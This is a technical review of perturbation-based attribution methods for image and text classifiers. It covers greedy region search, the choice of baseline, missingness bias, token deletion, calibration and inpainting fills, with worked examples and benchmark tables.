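With a few dozen superpixels, a search doesn't need gradients. A greedy search starts from a fully hidden image, tries adding each region, keeps the one that helps most and repeats until it has ranked them all. In the car example, it adds a wheel and then the windscreen, which brings the model's output to 1.0 in two steps and gives the best possible insertion score, 0.81. But if the model needs both wheels, neither helps at the first step, so the search picks the windscreen, and adding one wheel after that helps no more than adding a patch of sky.

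Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, describe two recent greedy methods, LIMA and VPS, that reward a set $S$ for being both sufficient and necessary. Apart from a constant, they maximise

$$F(S) = f(S) - f(U \setminus S)$$

where $f(S)$ is the output when only $S$ is visible and $U$ is the set of all regions. Researchers have often justified greedy search with a guarantee for submodular functions, in which the gain from adding a region can only shrink as the set grows. *PhaseWin* shows that the guarantee does not apply here. Under this formula, the gain from adding a region first always equals the gain from adding it last. Gains that can only shrink would then have to stay constant, so $F$ would be a plain sum of separate scores.

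The car example is one of these exceptions. $F$ rises by 0.6 for each wheel and for the windscreen, in any order, whether the model needs one wheel or both. Combining the two objectives cancels the interaction that appears when they are used separately.

Greedy search also requires many queries. Ranking 64 regions takes $64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = 2{,}080$ trials, and each trial needs two queries to compute $F$. PhaseWin reduces the number of queries by working in phases. In each phase, it scores all remaining regions once, accepts the best, sets aside those with much smaller gains, and rescores only a short list of the others before the next full scan. The number of queries then grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square.

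### Choosing a better starting set

Greedy search can miss regions that matter only together, because it adds them one at a time. In their paper on initialisation, Gu and colleagues propose two ways to find a good set first. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups and tests single groups and pairs. TRACE searches for the best set of exactly $k$ regions, usually 8 or 10 out of about 64:

1. It draws 32 random sets of $k$ regions and runs the model with only those regions visible.
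2. It takes the best seven sets and makes the regions that occur in them more likely in the next draw.
3. After five rounds, it returns the best set it has tried.

The result can serve as an explanation by itself or as the start of a full ranking. These are the scores for ResNet-101 on ImageNet images that it classified correctly:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
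|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| HSIC | 0.625 | 0.227 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 |
| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| TRACE, then Greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 |

The search methods have an advantage over RISE and HSIC in this test because they directly maximise the output on partly revealed images, which is what insertion measures. Starting from TRACE improves insertion slightly and worsens deletion, probably because TRACE searches only for sufficient sets. In the car example with $k = 2$, it would choose one wheel and the windscreen. This is the best start for insertion, but it leaves the other wheel to support the prediction during deletion.

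The gain from TRACE was larger with another network, CLIP ViT-L/14. On 100 images, insertion rose from 0.839 to 0.872, while random starting sets lowered it to about 0.826. The size of the set also affects which regions TRACE selects. When TRACE searched for eight regions, on average only 43% of its top four were also in the set it found when searching for four.

Gu and colleagues also applied TRACE to vision-language models that had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. Showing the models only the ten selected regions corrected 255 of 270 answers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Full greedy rankings corrected 268 and 298, but there were many more chances to succeed because any set along the ranking could count. The search maximises the probability of the correct answer, so it requires knowing that answer beforehand. The experiment shows that the pictures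 contained enough evidence for the right answer and that other regions had led the models to the wrong one.

### What the searches cost

| Method | Work for one image | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbations | 300 gradient steps | Needed |
| Extremal perturbations | 1,600 gradient steps for each area | Needed |
| Dabkowski and Gal's network | One pass, under 0.01 seconds | Only in training |
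| Greedy, about 64 regions | About 4,100 queries | Not needed |
| TRACE, then Greedy | About 3,700 queries | Not needed |
| PhaseWin | 1,500 to 2,200 queries | Not needed |
| TRACE alone | About 165 queries | Not needed |

Each gradient step includes a forward and a backward pass, so it takes more computation than a query. For six areas, extremal perturbations need 9,600 steps, which is more work than the 8,000 queries of RISE. The extra computation is worthwhile for fine masks, because one backward pass shows how to adjust hundreds of values at once. For models behind a web interface, only the region searches are possible.

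Gradients also take up memory on large models. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, IGOS++, which optimises a mask with gradients, took 22.0 seconds per image and used 35.2 GB, or 18.4 GB with memory-saving settings. TRACE took 15.8 seconds per image and used 7.2 GB.

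## How does the value put in a masked region change the attribution?

Every method described so far measures the difference between a region's content and whatever replaces it. For the same model, a region can therefore get a positive score with one baseline and a negative score with another. This is easiest to see in a linear model, for which Garreau and Mardaoui derived LIME's coefficients exactly.

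### Two regions and three baselines

Suppose that a model's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weight $\lambda_u$ for pixel $u$. As the number of masks grows, the LIME coefficient of superpixel $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value in the image and $\bar\xi_u$ is its value in the baseline. The kernel's bandwidth makes no difference here. Occlusion and KernelSHAP give the same numbers, because in a linear model hiding a region changes the output by the same amount whatever else is hidden.

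An example image has two one-pixel regions, with values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Region A has value 0.9 and weight 2, and region B has value 0.4 and weight 4, so the output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4.

| Baseline | Region A | Region B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| White (1) | −0.2 | −2.4 | −2.6 |

With a black baseline, both regions support the output about equally. With mid-grey, region B counts against it, and with white, both regions do. A has the higher score in every row, but many heatmaps show only the size of an effect and ignore its sign. Such a map would rank A first with black and B first with white. Sobol indices magnify the change because they use squared coefficients. A accounts for 56% of the variance with a black baseline and less than 1% with a white one.

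All six scores are correct. Each total is the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, and each score measures how the output would change if that pixel took the baseline's value. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations with chaotic behaviour. With the same network and method, changing the baseline changed the map, and the paper treats the two maps as answers to different questions. It also warns that a variable can look important merely because its value is far from the baseline.

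### Regions that match the baseline

If the baseline is 0.4, region B scores 0 despite its larger weight, because masking it leaves the image unchanged. Garreau and Mardaoui show this on a handwritten digit, using a linear model whose weights are largest in the lower right corner. One superpixel in that corner is entirely black, and with a black baseline LIME gives it a coefficient of zero.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates the problem with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of 0 would give blood sugar no importance for a patient whose level was 0, even though that level would be fatal. The article is about integrated gradients, which has the same weakness as masking. With a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale did not highlight the whale's black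 parts.

LIME's default fill, the superpixel's mean colour, has a less obvious version of this weakness. A one-pixel region equals its mean, so A and B would both score 0. In a larger superpixel, the score depends only on how the pixels differ from their average. A uniformly coloured superpixel therefore scores 0, and so does any superpixel where the model's weights are equal, because the differences cancel. The map for a linear model that relied on the overall brightness of a patch would be blank.

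Photographs are less extreme, and filling with the mean colour does remove texture and edges, which networks also respond to. But Garreau and Mardaoui note that a region's coefficient could be near zero whenever the fill resembles the region, however important the region is. The default fill will often resemble what it replaces, because segmentation algorithms group pixels of similar colour.

### What each baseline removes, leaves and adds

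A good baseline would remove all the information in a region without adding any. None of the simple ones does both:

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Colour and texture | The outline of the region | Dark shapes with hard edges |
| Mean colour of the dataset | Colour and texture | The outline of the region | Flat grey shapes |
| The region's own mean colour | Texture | The outline and average colour | Flat patches |
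| Blur | Fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours | An out-of-focus look |
| Random noise | Colour and texture | The outline of the region | A speckled texture |

Sarpong and Commey point out that an average input can be highly atypical. For example, no ordinary photograph is a uniform grey, so filling a masked region with the mean colour may not be a neutral choice.

Blurring the masked region keeps the image closer to a natural one, but Sturmfels and colleagues note that it favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. The middle of a smooth surface will therefore score lower than its edges even if the model uses both.

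They also consider a baseline that gives every pixel the permitted value farthest from its own, so that it doesn't match the image anywhere. In the two-region example, A would become black and B white, with scores of 1.8 and −2.4. But the result resembles a harsh photographic negative, so it still contains much of the original picture.

Random noise matches some pixels by chance, so Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions over many draws. For a linear model, this gives the same result as using the average baseline. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 would give A and B their mid-grey scores of 0.8 and −0.4, and a pixel with a value of exactly 0.5 would still score 0. Averaging helps more with a nonlinear model, whose output for an average image differs from its average output across images. The user must still choose a distribution to draw from, and Sturmfels and colleagues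 ask whether this only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline.

Recent measurements with gradient-based methods don't identify a best baseline either. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three methods on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18, using a score called DiffID, where higher is better:

| Method | Black (zero) | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
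| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| GIG, a variant of it | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| SIG, the paper's own variant | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method did best with a different baseline. The choice of baseline made nearly twice as much difference to integrated gradients as switching GIG from a black baseline to its best one. A comparison that uses the same baseline for every method can therefore favour one of them by accident.

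*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that constant colours gave similar average scores on most of its measures, while the effect of noise depended on the network. Uniform noise reduced the overlap between the map and the object by 31% on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but gave the best overlap on ResNet101. Even when two colours score equally well on average over a dataset, their maps can highlight different parts of the same photograph.

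### Farmland and tissue

In specialised images, a constant colour can itself be evidence. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied classifiers that label land use in satellite and aerial images. In one image, the model's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99 when they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle. Occlusion would therefore give the covered fields an attribution of −0.09, counting them as evidence against farmland. Farmland filled much of the scene, so the uncovered fields could explain why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose. With most of the image black, the score was still 0.38.

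Many satellite images also have bands outside the visible range. Klotz and colleagues point out that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal band, and that a near-infrared sensor always records some radiation. Filling a masked region with zero, or "black", in either band therefore represents a scene that could not exist.

The problem can also affect the object the model is looking for. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) tests perturbation choices for detecting floods in radar images. According to the paper, regions that match a constant baseline can receive low scores even when they are important. Calm water usually looks dark in radar images, so black is a risky baseline for this task.

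*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns of a similar problem with pathology slides, where masking a region with zeros or a solid colour creates artefacts that are not tissue and distort the attribution. The review does not measure this effect, but the reasoning is sound. A black square resembles nothing in a stained tissue section, and white is not neutral because it looks like bare glass.

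### Missingness bias in image classifiers

The farmland example is a single image, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how masking affects predictions across 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They call errors caused by how a region is hidden, rather than by the loss of its content, missingness bias.

They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They divided each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them in three orders: at random, most salient first and least salient first. Salience came from a gradient map of a ResNet-50, so it was only a rough guide to relevance. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet and deleted them from the input for the transformer.

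They recorded three things after each step:

- how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes, measured by entropy
- the share of images whose predicted class stayed the same
- how closely any new prediction was related in meaning to the original one, measured by distance in WordNet, a database of word relationships

As more patches turned black, the ResNet's predictions collapsed onto a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. These labels are reasonable descriptions of a grid of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the image's content.

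Filling the masked region with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results. Blur reduced the bias, but some of the improvement probably came from information the blur left behind, since the researchers could still roughly recognise the subject of a fully blurred photograph. The bias also appeared with superpixels and other convolutional networks, and it was weaker for very large patches.

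This matters most for methods that hide many regions at once. LIME and RISE hide about half of the image in a typical mask, well past the point where the ResNet's predictions stopped reflecting the image. Occlusion keeps the input closer to the original image. RISE's large, soft-edged cells may also reduce the bias, though Jain and colleagues did not test them.

Suppose that, in the car example, a black square against a bright sky looks a little like a window and lowers the score for "car" by 0.1. Occlusion and KernelSHAP would then give the sky a score of 0.1, as would LIME with a very wide kernel, although the sky holds no evidence for a car. If the drop instead depended only on the number of black squares, LIME would raise every region's coefficient by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. The bias can change the ranking when it depends on which regions are hidden and what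 surrounds them.

To see how much it affects real explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight baseline colours, which they made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how many of the top-ranked patches the two explanations shared. The ResNet's explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. In a second test, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's prediction no faster than removing random patches. That test also paints patches black, so it can't show whether LIME's ranking was wrong or whether the black paint drowned out a correct one. (*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of methods by deletion and insertion also depend on the baseline, which a later section takes up.)

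### Deleting patches from a vision transformer

A convolutional network slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it needs some value at every position. A vision transformer processes an image differently:

1. It cuts the image into patches, here of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position.
2. It passes the tokens through layers of self-attention, in which each token draws on information from the others.
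3. It produces a class from the result.

Self-attention can process any number of tokens, so one can hide a patch by deleting its token after the first step. The remaining tokens keep their original position codes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 tokens, so a mask that hides 75 patches leaves 121. This method needs no baseline because nothing replaces the missing patches.

ViT-S kept most of its predictions even when the tokens for large parts of the image were deleted. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original. Its LIME explanations also passed the test that the ResNet's had failed, because removing their top patches changed the prediction faster than removing random patches or those from another model's explanation.

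Part of this improvement comes from the architecture rather than the deletion. When Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the transformer too, it showed much less bias than the ResNet, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further. Deletion uses no baseline colour, so the perfect agreement between colours isn't evidence of accuracy. The transformer was also trained only on complete images, so the shorter sets of tokens are unfamiliar inputs too, although it handled them well and they seem to disrupt it less than painted patches do.

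Hiding a superpixel by deleting tokens removes somewhat more than intended, because every token the superpixel touches is deleted. A token is either present or absent, so the method can't provide the intermediate mask values that the original Sobol method and gradient-based mask searches use. Deleting tokens also requires access to the inside of the network, so LIME is no longer a black-box method when it uses this technique.

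### Why unfamiliar inputs make poor evidence

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) rejects the usual version of the argument that a model's output on an unfamiliar input is wrong. Earlier researchers had objected that when masking an input lowers the output, one can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the input's unfamiliarity. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained model there is no such ambiguity, because replacing the features changed the output. If the masked input had been familiar, the model would have been trained on different data and so would have been a different model.

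Hase and colleagues argue that a reader who is told a word was important assumes the model learned from its data to treat that word as evidence. On an input unlike anything in the training data, however, the output also depends on factors the explanation was not meant to reflect, such as the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings. The explanation then conveys something other than what its reader expects, which they call social misalignment.

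One example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a mask token and subtracts the new output from the original. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for the mask token, but that token never occurred in the training data, so the data did not determine its output. Suppose that two training runs both give "terrific" a positive score of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.8. The word's attribution would be 0.45 in the first run and 0.15 in the second, even though both models score the word the same.

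Most users of an attribution want to know what the model does with ordinary inputs, so for them a term that varies between otherwise equivalent models is noise. The model's behaviour on the mask token is still a fact about the model, wherever it came from, and it may be what matters to someone who will use the model on damaged or incomplete inputs.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer language models. They trained ten copies of each model on SNLI, which involves predicting whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which involves predicting whether a film review is positive. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. All five methods removed the same tokens, so any difference in the results came from how the tokens were removed.

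| Method | What happens to a hidden token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The other tokens can't draw on it |
| Mask token | A special token replaces it |
| Slice out | The text closes up around the gap |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent it |
| Marginalise | The model's predictions are averaged over words that another model suggests |

The attention mask and the mask token did best. Zero vectors, the closest equivalent to black pixels, lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Slicing tokens out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the same task by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did.

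Marginalising was the only method that filled the gaps with plausible words, yet it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Perhaps the suggested words added a meaning of their own. In "the film was ___", for example, a plausible word will usually express a judgement.

### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues propose making masked inputs familiar to the model through what they call counterfactual training. For every training example, they added a masked copy with the same label that kept between 5% and 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the replacement methods they retested. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

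Jain and colleagues tried the same approach with images, hiding half of the patches at random during training. The retrained ResNet was far less likely to change its prediction when patches went missing, and its LIME explanations became clearly better than random ones. The transformer behaved almost the same with and without the extra training.

Retraining on masked images also changes the model being explained. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by their wheels and ignores the windscreen. If it is retrained with half of every image hidden, the wheels will often be missing, so it may learn to use the windscreen as well. An explanation of the retrained model might then correctly highlight the windscreen, but that explanation would be wrong for the original. Jain and colleagues list this as a drawback of retraining, along with the computation it requires.

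The scores that Hase and colleagues report may contain traces of such a change. They used two common measures. Sufficiency is the loss of confidence when the model sees only the selected words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the loss when those words are removed, so higher is better. They are given here in percentage points for explanations found by random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the best one:

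| Dataset and measure | Standard training | With masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, sufficiency | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| SNLI, comprehensiveness | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 32.5 | 18.8 |

The explanations scored worse on these measures. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were too good, because it's easy to find a set of words that drives a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the resulting text is unlike its training data. But a model that has learned to predict from few words should also lose less confidence when the words it relies on most are removed, which would lower comprehensiveness without any artefact. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

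The mismatch between models disappears if people use the model that was trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues recommend this, and losing 0.7 points of accuracy may be acceptable. If the model is already in use or belongs to someone else, one must either explain a substitute or explain the original with its bias.

### Correcting the outputs afterwards

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. Missingness bias can be serious in medical data. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but it predicted "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour was still visible. Transformers can therefore show this bias when masked patches are replaced with black ones.

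To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs with how often it does so on complete ones:

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones. If the model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the value is about 0.37. Equal shares give 0.

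MCal replaces the model's raw class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected scores for a masked input predict the class that the model gave the complete input. Any local optimum of this fitting problem is also a global one. The correction has six numbers to fit for two classes but about a million for 1,000 classes, where it can overfit unless $W$ is simplified. The bias from masking changes with how much of the input is masked, and fitting a separate correction for each masking rate worked better than using one for all rates.

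Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias as much as retraining or changing the architecture did, and sometimes more. Filling in the mean colour or another simple substitute gave inconsistent results. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, has built-in support for empty cells in tables, but leaving cells empty made the bias worse on two datasets.

Matching the class frequencies is a modest goal, though, because a model that ignored the masked image and guessed classes at the right rates would also have a bias of 0. The correction may also improve attributions less than predictions. If MCal multiplies a model's single raw score by one constant and adds another, all the LIME coefficients are multiplied by the first constant, so the ranking of the regions stays the same. The ranking can change when there are several classes, when LIME explains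 a probability instead of a raw score, or when the correction varies with the masking rate.

Sridhar and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency scores on the brain scans after correction. But those scores also come from running the corrected model on masked inputs, so they don't show that the explanations describe the original model more accurately. MCal also needs the raw class scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

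All these remedies assume that the bias is accidental. Sridhar and colleagues note that someone could deliberately build a model that behaves differently on masked inputs, so that these explanations misrepresent what it normally relies on.

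## Does filling masked regions with a generative model solve the problem?

One can make the masked images look more like real ones instead of retraining the model or correcting its outputs. In inpainting, a generative model trained on photographs fills the hidden region with new content that matches its surroundings. It replaces a hidden patch of sky with more sky, and a hidden dog on a lawn with more lawn. The classifier then receives something close to an ordinary photograph, without black squares. This reduces some of the artefacts that constant colours cause, but it also changes what the scores measure.

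### Conditional and marginal removal

Let $S$ be the set of regions that a mask keeps, $x_S$ their content and $X_{\bar S}$ the unknown content of the hidden regions. Two averages can stand for the model's output when only $x_S$ is visible:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional average covers only hidden content that could occur with the visible part, while the marginal average covers hidden content from the whole dataset, whatever is visible. If a mask hides the lower half of a face, marginal removal pastes in the lower halves of random photographs, such as a wheel or a strip of beach, while conditional removal uses only lower halves that fit the rest of the face. *InstaSHAP* (2025) counts these two and the fixed baseline as the three most popular ways to remove a feature. *From Abstract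 to Actionable* (2025) also lists a uniform version, which treats every value in a feature's range as equally likely, even if some rarely occur.

The case for the conditional average comes from probability theory. If the model outputs the probability of a class given the whole image, then by the law of total probability, the probability given only the visible part is the average output over all possible hidden contents, weighted by how likely each is given the visible part. Covert and colleagues argue that only this form of removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and they prove that several other forms approximate it. But the argument is about what one should believe about the class after seeing part of the image, which can differ from which pixels the network uses.

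### Two regions that always match

Suppose a car's two headlights, A and B, are both on in half of the photographs and both off in the other half. The model outputs 1 if A is on and 0 if A is off, regardless of B. Both lights are on in the image to be explained. The table shows how far the output falls when A, B or both are hidden.

| Removal | Hide A | Hide B | Hide both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
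| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a black baseline, occlusion identifies A as the light the model uses. A white baseline would miss A, because a lit light covered in white still looks lit. With conditional filling, hiding A has no effect, because the generator infers from the visible B that A is on and redraws it. Both lights therefore score 0, although A alone determines the output.

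Methods that hide several regions at once make the opposite mistake: they credit B, which has no part in the prediction. Only the mask that hides both lights changes the output, so KernelSHAP and LIME with a very wide kernel give each light 0.25, half of the total credit. The error is smaller when the lights don't always match. If they agree in 90% of photographs, hiding A lowers the output by 0.1, and KernelSHAP gives A 0.3 and B 0.2.

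The conditional scores are a reasonable measure of how informative each region is, since B does carry information about the model's output, but they are misleading as a guide to what would happen if the bulb in B failed. We can test that with the black baseline, but this means running the model on a car with one light on, which never occurs in the data. We can trust the result here only because we know the formula. A real network's response to such an image might depend on accidents of training.

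The difference matters when the goal is to find a classifier's faults. The classifier in the husky and wolf study relied on snow. If a mask hides a patch of snow beside a wolf, a good inpainter will probably fill it with snow again, so the patch will score close to zero. The map could then fail to show the reliance on snow, unless enough of the masks hid most of the snow.

### Prediction difference analysis

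Nobody can compute the conditional average exactly for photographs. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to approximate it. The paper extended prediction difference analysis, a 2008 method that used marginal distributions, by making the replacement values depend on the surrounding pixels, since a pixel depends most strongly on its neighbours.

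1. The method slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels over the image, inside a larger patch of 14 by 14.
2. At each position, it draws ten possible contents for the window from a multivariate normal distribution, given the rest of the patch.
3. It runs the classifier on all ten versions and averages the probabilities of the class.
4. The score is the fall in the log odds, $\log_2\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$, where $p$ is the original probability and $\bar p$ is the average from step 3.

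A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 scores about 3.2. Each pixel's final score is the average over all windows that contain it.

For comparison, they tried marginal removal, filling each window with pixels from the same position in other images. They compared the maps by eye and found that the conditional maps concentrated more on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, the marginal version marked pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

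Zintgraf and colleagues note that under conditional removal, a pixel scores highly only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. Headlight A scored 0 because it failed the second condition. Their simple model used only a narrow border around each window, so it could not have redrawn a whole headlight. They expected stronger generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels further, which they regarded as an improvement.

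The method is also slow. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 window positions, so drawing ten samples at each requires more than 460,000 queries. The average time per image ranged from 20 minutes for AlexNet to 70 minutes for VGG.

### FIDO

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined a stronger generative model with a search for the best mask. Their method, FIDO (short for "fill in the dropout region"), searches for Dabkowski and Gal's smallest destroying region by minimising the first of these objectives, or for their smallest sufficient region by minimising the second:

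$$L_{\text{delete}} = E\Big[s(z) + \lambda \sum_u (1 - z_u)\Big], \qquad L_{\text{support}} = E\Big[-s(z) + \lambda \sum_u z_u\Big]$$

Here $z_u$ is 1 if the mask keeps pixel $u$ and 0 if it hides it, $s(z)$ is the log odds of the class on the filled image, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on size. (The paper prints the two size penalties the other way round, but that would reward large regions.)

FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5, instead of adjusting a single mask as meaningful perturbations do. It draws a batch of on/off masks from these probabilities, fills in the hidden pixels, runs the classifier and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. After 300 batches, which take about a minute, the probabilities are the attribution map. The on/off masks matter because they specify which pixels the generative model should fill in, whereas a half-dimmed pixel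 is neither missing nor fully visible.

Chang and colleagues compared six fills using the supporting objective, because the deletion objective produced more artefacts. Three were heuristic: the mean colour, a blur and random noise. Chang and colleagues called the other three generative, though the simplest, "Local", only averages nearby visible pixels. The other two, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a contextual attention network (CA), were trained to complete images.

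They used two measures on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet classifier. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the map overlaps the annotated box too little (an intersection over union of 0.5 or less). The saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, is

$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the share of the image inside the box around the map, and $p$ is the class probability when the classifier sees only that box, enlarged to full size. A small box that the classifier still recognises scores well. The metric crops the image instead of filling it, so it doesn't directly favour any of the fills. Lower is better on both measures.

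| Fill or method | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Grad-CAM, for comparison | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Fixed central box | 46.9% | 0.414 |

CA was by far the best fill on the saliency metric and the worst on localisation. Its maps also had the smallest share of their area outside the annotated boxes, so many were probably too small to overlap half of the object. Chang and colleagues hadn't expected close agreement with the boxes, because their method selects only the pixels needed to support the class. Those pixels can include context, such as the net around a fish.

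An ablation on 1,000 images showed that the best result required both the CA fill and the FIDO search. On the saliency metric, where lower is better, meaningful perturbations scored 1.097 with blur and 0.535 at best with CA. FIDO scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with CA.

In another test, Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 images and filled them in with several methods. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with the VAE and CA fills than with the others. The researchers take this as a sign of quality, since removing random pixels should not remove the object. However, a generator that redraws the object from the remaining pixels would also do well on this test, which is a drawback when the purpose is to remove the object.

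### An inpainter in occlusion, LIME and mask search

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, changed only the fill in three existing methods. They replaced the grey patch in occlusion, the grey superpixels in LIME and the blur in a mask search with output from the inpainter DeepFill-v1, the same network as CA. They tested the modified methods on 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from the scene dataset Places365, with a separate ResNet-50 and inpainter for each dataset.

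The mask search was a simplified version of meaningful perturbations. In preliminary experiments, adding an inpainter to the original version had not made its maps more accurate. This was blamed on the original's unstable optimisation and its penalties on mask size and roughness, so the simplified version drops those penalties. It starts with nothing hidden and hides two more mask cells at each step until the class probability reaches chance level.

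In the table, the first number in each cell is for the usual fill and the second for the inpainter.

| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | Mask search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet (lower is better) | 41.90%, 38.95% | 28.05%, 26.55% | 24.40%, 24.03% |
| Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | 0.200, 0.177 | 0.136, 0.117 | 0.153, 0.131 |
| Deletion, Places365 (lower is better) | 0.256, 0.194 | 0.192, 0.158 | 0.198, 0.187 |
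| Structural similarity, ImageNet (higher is better) | 0.698, 0.781 | 0.553, 0.647 | 0.476, 0.479 |
| Rank correlation, ImageNet (higher is better) | 0.404, 0.317 | 0.573, 0.667 | 0.522, 0.698 |

The last two rows compare maps of the same image made with different settings. Agarwal and Nguyen varied the patch size for occlusion, the random masks for LIME and the mask resolution for the search.

The deletion results are the best evidence for inpainting here. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, much as the older methods do, so any bias should favour those methods, yet inpainting did better in all six comparisons. Inpainting improved localisation only slightly for the mask search. For occlusion, it reduced the localisation error, but the result was still no better than drawing the box around the whole image.

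Inpainting helped on only some measures. It made no real difference to LIME's saliency metric on either dataset, and it lowered the rank correlation between occlusion maps on both.

The mask search that used the inpainter also had a lower localisation error than FIDO with CA, at 24.0% against 27.9%. Chang and colleagues had reported a much higher error for FIDO, 57.0%. Much of the difference between the two FIDO figures may come from the test, because Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best threshold for turning each method's maps into boxes and used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

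They also looked for the reason behind the gains. About a fifth of LIME's grey-masked images had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a fungus) as their top class, while the top classes of the inpainted images were spread almost evenly. A large grey patch entirely outside the object's box still changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. Some of this change could come from the model's use of context, but the grey fill probably accounts for much of the difference between the two fills.

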